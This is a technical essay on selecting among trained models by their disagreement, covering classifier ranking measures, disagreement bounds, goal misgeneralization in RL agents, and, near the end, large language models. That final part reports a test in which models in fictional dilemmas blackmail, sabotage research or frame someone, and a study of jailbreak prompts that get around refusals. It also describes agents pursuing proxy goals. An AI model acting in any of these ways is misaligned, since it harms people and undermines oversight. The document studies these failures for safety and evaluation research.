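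Disagreement can rank candidates correctly even when they are too poorly calibrated for us to assume that it equals their error. In these results, agreement ranked classifiers better on RxRx1, a set of cell images (0.98), than on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects (0.93), although calibration was much worse on the cell images.

A different approach scores each candidate alone. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, argue that a good classifier should be confident about individual inputs and also use the full range of labels, since a network in unfamiliar conditions often puts almost everything into a few classes. Their preferred measure arranges the predicted probabilities for $n$ inputs and $k$ classes in a matrix $P$ and computes

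$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}},$$

where $\lVert P\rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. With two classes, a network that is certain of every answer and uses both labels equally scores 1. One that is certain everything is a cat scores 0.71, and one that gives 50% to each label on every input scores 0.5. A perfect classifier would also score only 0.71 if every image did show a cat, so the measure assumes fairly balanced classes.

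Deng and colleagues report that the nuclear norm was the most reliable of twelve measures, both for estimating one classifier's accuracy on many datasets and for ranking many classifiers on one dataset. Agreement between candidates was not among the twelve. The nuclear norm did much worse in *ODP-Bench*, which suggests that how measures rank depends heavily on the datasets and classifiers tested.

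### Separating near-equals

A method can achieve a high rank correlation over a mixed collection of classifiers mostly by separating weak ones from strong ones. Yu and colleagues tested thresholded confidence on one part of NICO++, a dataset for testing object recognition against unfamiliar backgrounds. The correlation was 0.95 over all the classifiers but only 0.46 within the method's top ten, eight of which belonged to the true top ten. Among seeds with similar validation scores, the correlation is likely to be closer to 0.46. The overall correlation can also understate how well a method ranks the best classifiers. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fooled an earlier network, one confidence measure had a correlation of 0.42 overall and 0.93 among the tenth of classifiers it ranked highest.

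Before trying to rank near-equals, an engineer can find out how much the choice could matter. Inputs on which two classifiers give the same answer add equally to both error rates, so the rates can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which the answers differ. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, turn this into a guarantee from a finite sample. If $f$ and $h$ disagree on $r$ of $m$ unlabelled inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample,

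$$R(f)\le R(h)+\overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(r,m,\delta),$$

where $R$ is the true error rate and $\overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(r,m,\delta)$ is the largest disagreement rate that would still produce $r$ or fewer disagreements with probability at least $\delta$. For 200 disagreements in 10,000 inputs and $\delta=0.01$, it is just under 2.4%. Choosing the worse of these two candidates would cost at most 2.4 points of accuracy, provided that future inputs resemble the sample. The engineer must also pick the pair before looking at the sample, or allow for having compared many pairs.

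The same inequality can bound a network's error itself if $h$ is a surrogate with a known error bound. In the tightest version, Bazinet and colleagues trained the surrogate on a random part of the data and tested it on the rest. All their bounds hold with 99% confidence.

| Data | Measured error of the target | Bound with a randomly trained surrogate | Best earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.50% | 1.79% | 86.55% |
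| CIFAR-10, photographs | 5.84% | 17.36% | 90.58% |

This is a large improvement on earlier bounds for an unmodified network, but it does not guarantee performance under new conditions. The surrogate's bound comes from labelled data, and both that data and the unlabelled sample must follow the distribution on which the network will be used. If the unlabelled inputs come from a different distribution, the inequality still limits the gap between the two networks on that distribution, but both could have a high error.

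### Buying a few labels

If the gap is too large to ignore, the most useful inputs to label are those on which the candidates disagree. When two candidates disagree on 200 of 10,000 images, labelling those 200 shows which is more accurate on the whole set. A random sample of 200 would contain about four of those images.

With many candidates, it is less obvious which image to label next. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CODA for choosing it. CODA first adds up all the candidates' predictions for each image and provisionally treats the label with the highest total as correct. From these labels it estimates how often each candidate gives each answer for each true class. The estimates are uncertain, so they give each candidate a probability of being the best. CODA then selects the image whose label would reduce uncertainty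 about the best candidate the most on average. An expert labels that image, CODA updates its estimates for every candidate, and the cycle repeats.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 classifiers. It found a classifier within a percentage point of the best on over half the tasks using fewer than 25 labels, and on over 80% using fewer than 100. They also measured how far each method's current choice fell short of the best classifier, and added up these shortfalls over the first 100 labels. CODA had the smallest total on 18 tasks. The simpler rule of labelling the image the candidates disagree on most was much less consistent. It came first on three tasks, but on a task that moved from clip art to sketches, its average shortfall was 9.2 points, compared with 2.5 for random labelling and 0.5 for CODA.

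On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, CODA's choices fell short by 22 points on average, compared with 3.7 for random labelling. Most of the sentences belong to one class, but CODA overestimated how balanced the classes were and came to favour a classifier that always gave the same answer. It also did worse than random labelling on CivilComments, a set of online comments of which a minority are toxic. An engineer could guard against this by first labelling a small random sample to see how common each class is.

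Before CODA received any labels, its starting estimates matched or beat earlier label-free selection methods on 20 of the 26 tasks. Still, Kay and colleagues describe label-free selection in general as unreliable in realistic conditions. Where an expert can judge individual answers, it seems much safer to base the final choice on a few dozen labels than on a better formula for agreement.

### Average against worst case

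All these methods measure how often candidates differ, whereas the PDT measures the most they can differ. These measures can rank candidates in opposite order. Suppose that most policies in a pool push a cart at position $x$, between −10 and 10, back towards the centre with force $-x$. Candidate A pushes with $-x+1$, so it differs slightly from the others everywhere. Candidate B pushes with $-x+50\max(0,x-9.6)$, so it matches the others exactly up to 9.6 but drives the cart off the right-hand edge beyond about 9.8.

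| Difference from the other policies | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest, anywhere from −10 to 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Average, positions spread evenly from −10 to 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average, positions spread evenly from 9.6 to 10 | 1 | 10 |

Ranking by average difference puts B ahead of A if the cart can be anywhere, but A ahead of B if it starts near the edge. Ranking by largest difference puts A ahead both times, because the largest difference does not depend on how often each position occurs.

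Average disagreement suits a deployment in which inputs arrive independently, the sample represents them well and mistakes are about equally serious. Examples are sorting photographs and routing customer messages, where a classifier that fails on one odd kind of input may still be the best choice. Worst-case disagreement matters more when one bad output can end the task or injure someone, when the mix of inputs may change, or when somebody might deliberately look for inputs that cause failures. However, using it can mean rejecting a good candidate because of an input that never occurs.

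### From classifiers to policies

Unlike a classifier's answers, a policy's actions affect what it observes next. Baek and colleagues mention robots as a cause of distribution shift for this reason, although all their experiments use classifiers. For a policy, unlabelled data from the new conditions would be a recording made while a human operator or an older controller was in charge, so it might not include situations that a candidate would reach.

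Small disagreement rates are therefore less reassuring. If two policies choose the same action on 99% of recorded steps, and we assume the steps are independent, the chance that they never differ over a 500-step episode is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. After they first differ, they may see different inputs, so the recording may no longer match what both of them face. The agreement rate is the same whether that difference is harmless or decides the episode. Labels are also harder to obtain, because several actions may be acceptable at one moment and an expert may need to see what follows before judging any of them.

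There is little direct evidence on how well average disagreement selects policies. Amir and colleagues came close when they tried a 1,000-sample substitute for the PDT, but they drew inputs evenly from a box instead of from recordings and looked for the largest difference instead of the average. A fair test would record an existing controller in the new conditions, rank a pool of policies by average disagreement on those recordings, and run every policy in those conditions to compare rewards.

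Recordings can also improve a worst-case comparison, because someone without a simulator can base the input bounds on them. A recording shows the ranges that speeds, delays or distances take and which combinations occur. An engineer could widen those ranges to allow for states that the older controller avoided, and use the result as the verifier's input domain.

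## When the candidates agree and are all wrong

Take a pool of 16 candidates, of which 6 have learned the right rule and 10 have learned the same wrong shortcut. Two candidates from the same group have a PDT of 1, and two from different groups have a PDT of 9. The disagreement scores are

$$\mathrm{DS}(\text{right})=\frac{5\cdot 1+10\cdot 9}{15}=6.33,\qquad \mathrm{DS}(\text{wrong})=\frac{9\cdot 1+6\cdot 9}{15}=4.2.$$

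MAX cuts at the gap between 4.2 and 6.33, which removes all six right candidates in the first round. PERCENTILE removes four of them in the first round and the other two in the second, when they score 8.27 against 2.45 for the rest. The survivors are all wrong, even though the verifier has correctly proved that they differ by at most 1 everywhere in $\Psi$.

The right candidates agree with each other just as closely as the wrong ones do. When two groups have equal internal agreement and agree less with each other, the larger group always gets the lower disagreement score. Training more candidates makes the problem worse. If each seed has a 40% chance of learning the right rule, the right candidates form a majority in 14% of pools of 16, but in fewer than 2% of pools of 100.

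In Amir and colleagues' pools, the rejected bad policies disagreed with each other more than the rejected good ones did. Whether bad policies agree in other pools depends on why they fail.

### Shortcuts that many seeds learn

A policy that cannot cope with new conditions may do almost anything, so two such policies are unlikely to behave alike. But a policy can also stay competent and pursue the wrong goal, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This can happen when a proxy, such as a place or a colour, coincides with the real goal throughout training.

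The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a second game, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests was rewarded. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. With the proportions reversed, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across several seeds. Under those conditions, policies trained from different seeds would mostly agree on the same proxy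 goal.

An average success rate can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so the standard agent's rate is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

In the largest test of what the seed changes, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze. They changed only the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They then replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem. Most agents strongly preferred the gem and went to it efficiently, but several had no preference. If the designer had wanted agents to seek lines, a filter based on agreement would probably have kept the gem-seekers.

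The majority did not hold when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the agents then preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. This seems to be because the network receives images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. An agent that relies on the green channel detects a green line well and a red line poorly. Another 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. Much of what looked like a preference for colour over shape was an arbitrary choice of channel, although that choice explained only about half of the variation between agents ($R^2=0.56$).

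Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one of them remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. If the designer had cared about colour, that agent would have been the best candidate on this test, and its disagreement with the other 511 would have counted against it.

The in-distribution filter cannot remove such shortcuts when they lose little reward during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and following the proxy loses reward in a share $\alpha$ of training levels. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If $\alpha$ is 1%, the shortfall is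 at most 0.01, which is easily hidden by ordinary differences between seeds.

### Independent programs that fail together

Software engineers tested a similar assumption decades earlier. In N-version programming, several people write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer counts as correct. The method improves reliability most if versions written independently also fail independently. Some engineers even proposed testing two versions only by comparing their answers, because they thought two programs were unlikely to contain the same fault.

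Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, collected 27 programs from students at two universities. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and checked the results against a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases.

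In 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. That is about ten times the roughly 126 cases expected from the programs' individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one part of the task, a program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Two programs with this fault used different overall algorithms. One failed 231 times and the other 37, but the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people make the same mistakes there without copying each other. They also suggest that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily and leave the common ones behind. Filtering a pool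 of networks by validation score could similarly remove those with unusual mistakes and keep those with common ones.

Shared failures don't necessarily produce a wrong majority. At most eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same case, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time, while a vote among three could have gone wrong. Knight and Leveson also caution that they studied only one application. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

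Networks in a pool are even less independent than the students' programs. They usually share their training data, architecture and training algorithm, and differ only in their random seed.

### When several different policies are correct

The selection method assumes each task has a single solution, so it can also fail when good policies disagree. If all the candidates are good, this assumption does little harm, because the engineer discards some good policies but keeps others. It becomes dangerous when the good policies split into several groups and a smaller number of bad ones share a mistake.

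In the next example, 11 of the 16 candidates are correct, but they use three different strategies. Distances are again 1 within a group and 9 between groups.

| Group | Candidates | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|
| First correct strategy | 4 | 7.40 |
| Second correct strategy | 4 | 7.40 |
| Third correct strategy | 3 | 7.93 |
| Shared mistake | 5 | 6.87 |

More than two thirds of the pool is correct, yet the wrong candidates have the lowest score. PERCENTILE and MAX both end with only wrong candidates left. Candidates that share a mistake can therefore be selected without being a majority, as long as they are the largest group that agrees.

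If each of the four groups had four members, every candidate would score 7.4. The procedure would then stop immediately and return all 16, even though most pairs are 9 apart. Equal scores mean that the candidates all disagree with the pool to the same degree, but that degree can be high.

### Identical in training and different afterwards

Proving that policies agree under one set of conditions gives little evidence that they will agree under another. Gross and colleagues showed this with the taxi policies described earlier, 82 of which behaved identically while completing five jobs. They call this the Rashomon effect, in which models make the same predictions but rely on different features internally. By one measure of how strongly each input affects the output, some of the 82 relied more on remaining fuel and others more on position.

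The researchers then followed five of these policies as the number of jobs increased. The number of completed jobs is one of the policies' inputs, so longer tasks also give them values outside their training data. The table shows the probability of completing every job.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
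| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote in each state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With seven jobs, policy 2 was the only policy that always finished, but a vote among all five did too. The failing policies' mistakes must have differed enough for the right actions to win the votes that mattered, as the *Anna Karenina* hypothesis would predict. With eight jobs, the vote never finished, while policy 2 sometimes did. The extra job turned agreement from a better guide than a randomly chosen policy into a worse one, and the five-job results could not have shown where this would happen.

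Between them, the five policies still included the right actions. Gross and colleagues listed every action that at least one policy would take in each state. Using a model checker, they found that some way of choosing from these lists always completes the task, even with ten jobs. But finding it requires a model of the longer task, which an engineer could also use to test each candidate directly.

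### Agreement that comes from the training method

An engineer can also raise agreement without making the networks any more accurate. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study models that predict a number and measure their disagreement as the average squared difference between their predictions, $D(f_1,f_2)$. Let $\mathrm{MSE}$ be a model's average squared error and $\bar f$ the average of the two models. Then

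$$D(f_1,f_2)=2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_1)+\mathrm{MSE}(f_2)-2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f)\big).$$

For example, if the right answer is 0 and the models predict 3 and 5, their squared errors are 9 and 25, and the squared error of their average is 16. The formula gives $2(34-32)=4$, which is the squared difference between 3 and 5. The models' disagreement depends on how much the error falls when their predictions are averaged, and it falls little when both models are wrong in the same direction.

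Eaton and colleagues use this to show that ordinary training choices can make disagreement as small as one likes. One of their cases is stacking, which trains $k$ base models and then fits the best weighted combination of them. If two people do this separately, their expected disagreement is at most

$$4(\bar R_k-\bar R_{2k}),$$

where $\bar R_k$ is the expected error with $k$ base models. So the two results agree closely whenever doubling the number of base models would barely reduce the error. That can happen because the error is already low, or because more models of the same kind don't help.

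If one base model in a million predicts perfectly and the rest have learned nothing useful, two people who each stack ten models will almost certainly get equally useless predictors that agree closely. The error falls only when the number of stacked models, $k$, approaches a million. Eaton and colleagues prove similar bounds for neural networks, with the number of neurons in place of $k$, which hold if training finds nearly the best network of a given size.

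These bounds concern average disagreement on the training distribution, so two networks could satisfy them and still have a large PDT in new conditions. They do show why greater agreement among a training method's networks is not a reason for an engineer to prefer that method. For instance, the method that Hussing and colleagues use to make separate runs behave alike could lower every disagreement score in a pool without improving any policy. If a pool mixes methods, candidates from the more consistent method could score well merely because they resemble each other.

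### Breaking the shortcut during training

The most direct fix is to change the training data so that the shortcut stops working. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

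Other tasks need more training levels in which the proxy and the goal call for different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of such levels. In two of the games, ordinary training produced agents that followed the proxy until this share reached about 10%, and in the third until it reached about 1%.

They also tested training methods that repeatedly choose levels with high regret, where the current policy earns much less than the best possible policy. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret exactly where the proxy misleads it, so these methods find the rare informative levels and train on them more often. In a game where the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while ordinary training needed about 10%. But in the game with keys and chests, one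 of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret poorly. Every version needs a simulator that can produce informative levels and a reward that is correct in them.

There is less evidence for varying the architecture. Li and colleagues' results on parentheses suggest that it could add a missing rule to the pool, but no experiment described here has tested whether mixed architectures prevent a wrong majority. They may not, because training in general tends to favour simple features. Lee, Yao and Finn argue in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) that this can lead an ordinary group of separately trained networks to rely on the same shortcut.

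### Training candidates to disagree

If the candidates do not learn different rules by chance, training can encourage them to. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, on top of shared features. Each head is trained to classify the training data correctly while giving answers on the new inputs that are statistically independent of the other heads' answers. If the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, for instance, one head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background.

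DivDis penalizes mutual information between heads, a measure of how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Rewarding opposite answers would not be enough, because a head that reverses another's answers on the new inputs still relies on the same feature. An optional second penalty stops a head from giving the same label to every new input.

The engineer then asks for labels on the inputs where the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets the most right. In the example, one photograph of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between the heads. Lee and colleagues tested tasks in which a misleading feature predicted every training label perfectly. On these tasks, DivDis with 4 labels from the new conditions outperformed two methods that further trained a network on 128.

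Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, describe a similar method called D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally. The second must fit the same training data but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on inputs from the new conditions. With two classes, the penalty on each such input is

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big),$$

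where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the networks give to the first class. If both give 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives 0.1 instead, it falls to 0.20.

The justification for D-BAT assumes that at least one network that fits the training data is also right in the new conditions. Any other network's error there can then be no larger than its greatest disagreement with the networks that fit the training data. A pool of seeds contains only a few of those networks, probably the ones that training reaches most easily, so its members can agree closely even if none of them resembles a correct network. D-BAT deliberately searches for a network that fits the training data but disagrees with the first one. Finding one does not show that the first is wrong, however, since a flexible network can fit the training data and still give absurd answers elsewhere.

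Candidates trained this way should not go through the disagreement filter, because it would tend to remove them for doing what they were trained to do. The engineer has to choose among them using outside information, such as labels. For a policy, the engineer could ask an expert which action is acceptable in the situations where the candidates differ most, or check a written requirement. Both methods were developed for classifiers and would need separate testing on control policies.

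### Warning signs in the distance table

An engineer can often see that a pool is split into groups before removing any candidates. In the opening example, 60 of the 120 pairs have a PDT of 1 and the other 60 have a PDT of 9. If the ten wrong candidates had all failed differently, only the 15 pairs of right candidates would have been close. To find such groups in real data, the engineer can link every pair whose PDT is below some limit and see which candidates are connected. If there are two or more tight clusters, the *Anna Karenina* hypothesis does not hold for the pool, and a cluster's size is no reason to trust it.

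The same check is useful after selection. The hypothesis predicts that rejected candidates will mostly disagree with each other. If they agree as closely as the survivors do, the procedure has probably removed a coherent alternative. If the selection used the c-distance, which can hide a split, the engineer should repeat the check with the plain absolute difference.

Once the clusters are known, choosing between them may take little work. The engineer can take one policy from each cluster and show an expert what each would do on the input where the verifier found that their actions differ most. Clear answers on a few such inputs could settle the choice for the whole pool, whereas the disagreement scores would only have shown how many policies agree with each other.

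Candidates that agree in one input domain may disagree in another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents mostly agreed when choosing between a yellow gem and a red line, but disagreed when the line was green. The distances are therefore worth computing over several domains, especially ones that separate features that always occurred together in training.

If only 5% of seeds learn the right rule, a pool of 16 has a 44% chance of containing none of those seeds. If the candidates in such a pool all share a shortcut, they form a single tight cluster, and the table looks just as it would if every candidate were right. Detecting the mistake then requires information from outside the pool, such as the observation that the coin was at the end of every training level.

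## What could carry over to choosing among large models

Large language models pose the same selection problem as the Cartpole policies, because several candidates can do equally well on a test and behave differently outside it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One of Anthropic's tests places a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 (trained the existing model further) on thousands of invented dilemmas similar to those in the test. The best version of this data reduced the misconduct rate on the test from 22% to about 3%, and more data of the same kind lowered it to about 1%. But training on such cases did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits.

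The team matched this test result with a much smaller dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model trained on that data also did best in the audits. No one could have told the two models apart from their test scores alone. They differed in training data, not just in seed, but a developer would find it just as hard to choose between them.

### Candidates that a developer can afford

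Amir and colleagues trained every candidate from scratch. Doing the same with large language models would mean repeating pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *PolyPythias* stopped at 410 million parameters because of computing costs, and the largest set of repeated runs it mentions is ten models with 7 billion parameters each. A developer can more easily repeat later stages such as fine-tuning, but *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even these comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

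Models fine-tuned with different seeds can differ noticeably. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes groups of five fine-tuned models that differed only in seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Ginjala and colleagues trained speech recognisers that differed far more on unfamiliar recordings than on familiar ones. When the researchers switched off dropout, the random disabling of units during training, 78% of the spread in their main fairness measure remained, so the order of the training data probably caused most of the spread. This suggests that a developer could get varied candidates just by reshuffling the data.

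But fine-tuned copies of one model also inherit many of the same weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models with one billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same training with different seeds. They sent every version 3,212 prompts designed to get around its refusals, recorded how often it failed to refuse each one, and calculated how closely these failure rates matched between models.

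| What the two models share | Average correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Fine-tuned copies in a pool would therefore share most of their weak points, so a disagreement score could not reveal those. Repeating the pretraining would add much more variety, and also changing the data would add only a little more. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware, the new model's weak points matched the original's barely more closely than those of a model trained with a different seed.

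Two models' failure rates can be highly correlated even if one model fails more often. For example, if one model fails on three prompts 10%, 20% and 60% of the time, and another fails on them 20%, 30% and 70% of the time, the correlation is 1. Chang and colleagues attribute 19% of the variation in models' average failure rates to the seed used in safety training. Choosing among fine-tuned copies could therefore yield a model that fails less often overall, but it would probably still fail on the same kinds of prompt as the others.

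A developer could also vary a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model specification, a written account of how a model should behave, before fine-tuning them. Models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which specification the documents discussed. Using different specifications would make a pool of models more varied, but the researchers were studying how to improve training and did not use the method to select models.

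### Pools of reward models

The closest counterpart to a pool of policies is a set of reward models, which score a language model's responses to supply the reward for its training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models from different seeds at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. For each task, such as predicting which of two responses people prefer or whether a summary is faithful to its source, they fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per size.

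Within each set of 25 reward models, accuracy on held-out data from the training source had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 points. The models differed much more when choosing among new responses. Given the same 16 summaries or replies, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave the top score to different ones more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, in line with what Chang and colleagues later found for refusals.

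Comparing reward models requires care with the distance function. People's choices between two responses to a prompt $x$ determine only the difference between their scores, so adding any amount $C(x)$ to both scores changes nothing:

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+C(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)+C(x)\big)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Two reward models can therefore rank every response identically even though their raw scores are far apart. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a training penalty that keeps the sum of the scores for each pair of responses close to zero. An engineer computing a PDT could instead compare each model's score differences between paired responses, which do not depend on $C(x)$.

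Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models five at a time, for example by averaging their scores, rather than using disagreement to discard any. In one summarization test, they picked the highest-scoring of several summaries and used a larger reward model to compare it with an ordinary one. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from the same pretraining run and 90% with five from different runs. Whether removing outliers first would have improved these results is an open question. Testing this on their 25 models would take little compute, since the researchers released the pretrained checkpoints.

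### What a verifier can still cover

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) can receive about $10^{470}$ different prompts of 100 tokens. Computing bounds for a whole range of inputs at once helps little, because almost every point in a box around the numbers that represent a text corresponds to no text.

The network itself is another obstacle, since the leading verifier left many queries unsettled on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. A language model also generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so a query about a 500-token response would need 500 linked copies of the network. Someone would also have to express the unwanted response as a formula. "The score for moving forward is highest" is easy to write down, but there is no comparable formula for blackmail. For these reasons, it is not feasible to prove a bound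 on how much two large models can differ over all prompts.

A small classifier attached to a large model is much easier to analyse. The large model turns a text or an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers of fixed length, and the classifier turns the embedding into a score, for instance for how dangerous a request is. Suppose that a developer trains several such classifiers on the same unchanged large model, and that each is a simple weighted sum, $f_i(z)=w_i\cdot z+b_i$, where $z$ is the embedding. If the system scales every embedding to length 1, the largest possible difference between two classifiers is

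$$\max_{\lVert z\rVert=1}|f_1(z)-f_2(z)|=\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert+|b_1-b_2|.$$

For example, if the weights differ by 0.3 in one position and by −0.4 in another, and $b_1=b_2$, no prompt can make the two scores differ by more than $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$. This limit is a true PDT over all prompts if the domain is every embedding of length 1, and computing it requires no verifier.

Classifiers with hidden layers need a verifier, but they can be small enough to verify, like the SafeNLP sentence classifier in the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe. An engineer could use the joined-network method to compare several classifiers of this size, or check them against a written requirement such as "flag everything in this region of embeddings".

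These proofs cover only the classifier. If the large model gives a dangerous request and a harmless one almost the same embedding, every classifier in the pool will probably treat them alike and so agree on the same mistake. The bound may also be loose, because real text probably produces only a small fraction of the possible embeddings. Selecting attached classifiers by their PDT is a proposal, since the selection experiments used only complete networks.

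### Measuring disagreement without a proof

For the large model itself, an engineer has to estimate disagreement from a sample of prompts. One option is to compare the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, do this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

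$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the two models' probabilities for token $v$. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives both 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. The measure is precise, but it treats a harmless choice between synonyms as a disagreement.

Comparing what the responses do avoids this, as Chang and colleagues did with refusals. But models usually sample their tokens at random, so even two identical models can respond differently to the same prompt. Chang and colleagues drew 20 responses per prompt and corrected the correlations for the remaining noise. A worst-case comparison would be especially vulnerable to this noise, since the largest difference found among thousands of prompts may be due to chance. An engineer could draw new responses to the prompts where the models differed most and measure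 the difference again.

### Agreement-on-the-line after fine-tuning

Agreement-on-the-line, which estimates accuracy from how often classifiers agree, works for fine-tuned models only if the pool of models is varied enough. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested it on older models such as GPT-2, OPT and CLIP. For each task, the researchers added a small output layer (a head) to a pretrained model. They created each pool by giving the heads different random starting weights, changing the order of the training data, or training each copy on a different 10% of the data. The table shows the average error of the resulting estimates as a percentage of the true score.

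| What varied within the pool | Corrupted photographs | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Choice of data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

When only the data varied, the models agreed almost as often under the new conditions as under the old ones, even though their accuracy fell. Their shared pretraining presumably led them to make the same mistakes. An engineer who relied on their agreement would have overestimated every model's accuracy. Varying the head worked better, but a chatbot that a developer fine-tunes directly has no new head to vary.

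The method also gave good estimates on question answering and on judging sentence pairs when the pool mixed language models from different families, including GPT, OPT and Llama. It failed for pretrained models without any fine-tuning, and the researchers left long written responses for later work.

### Consensus as a way to pick answers

Different language models can also check each other's answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each problem and four models from different developers solve it independently. Liu then kept a solution whose answer matched the one most of the four gave. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method was 56.7% accurate, compared with 36.7% for choosing the first model's most common answer. No method of choosing among the solutions could have done better, because all 12 were wrong for each of the remaining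 problems.

The same idea works for programs, where agreement is easier to define. Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on a shared set of inputs, much as one would compare two policies. When all the models' programs agreed, 95.2% passed separate tests, compared with 52.9% when they split.

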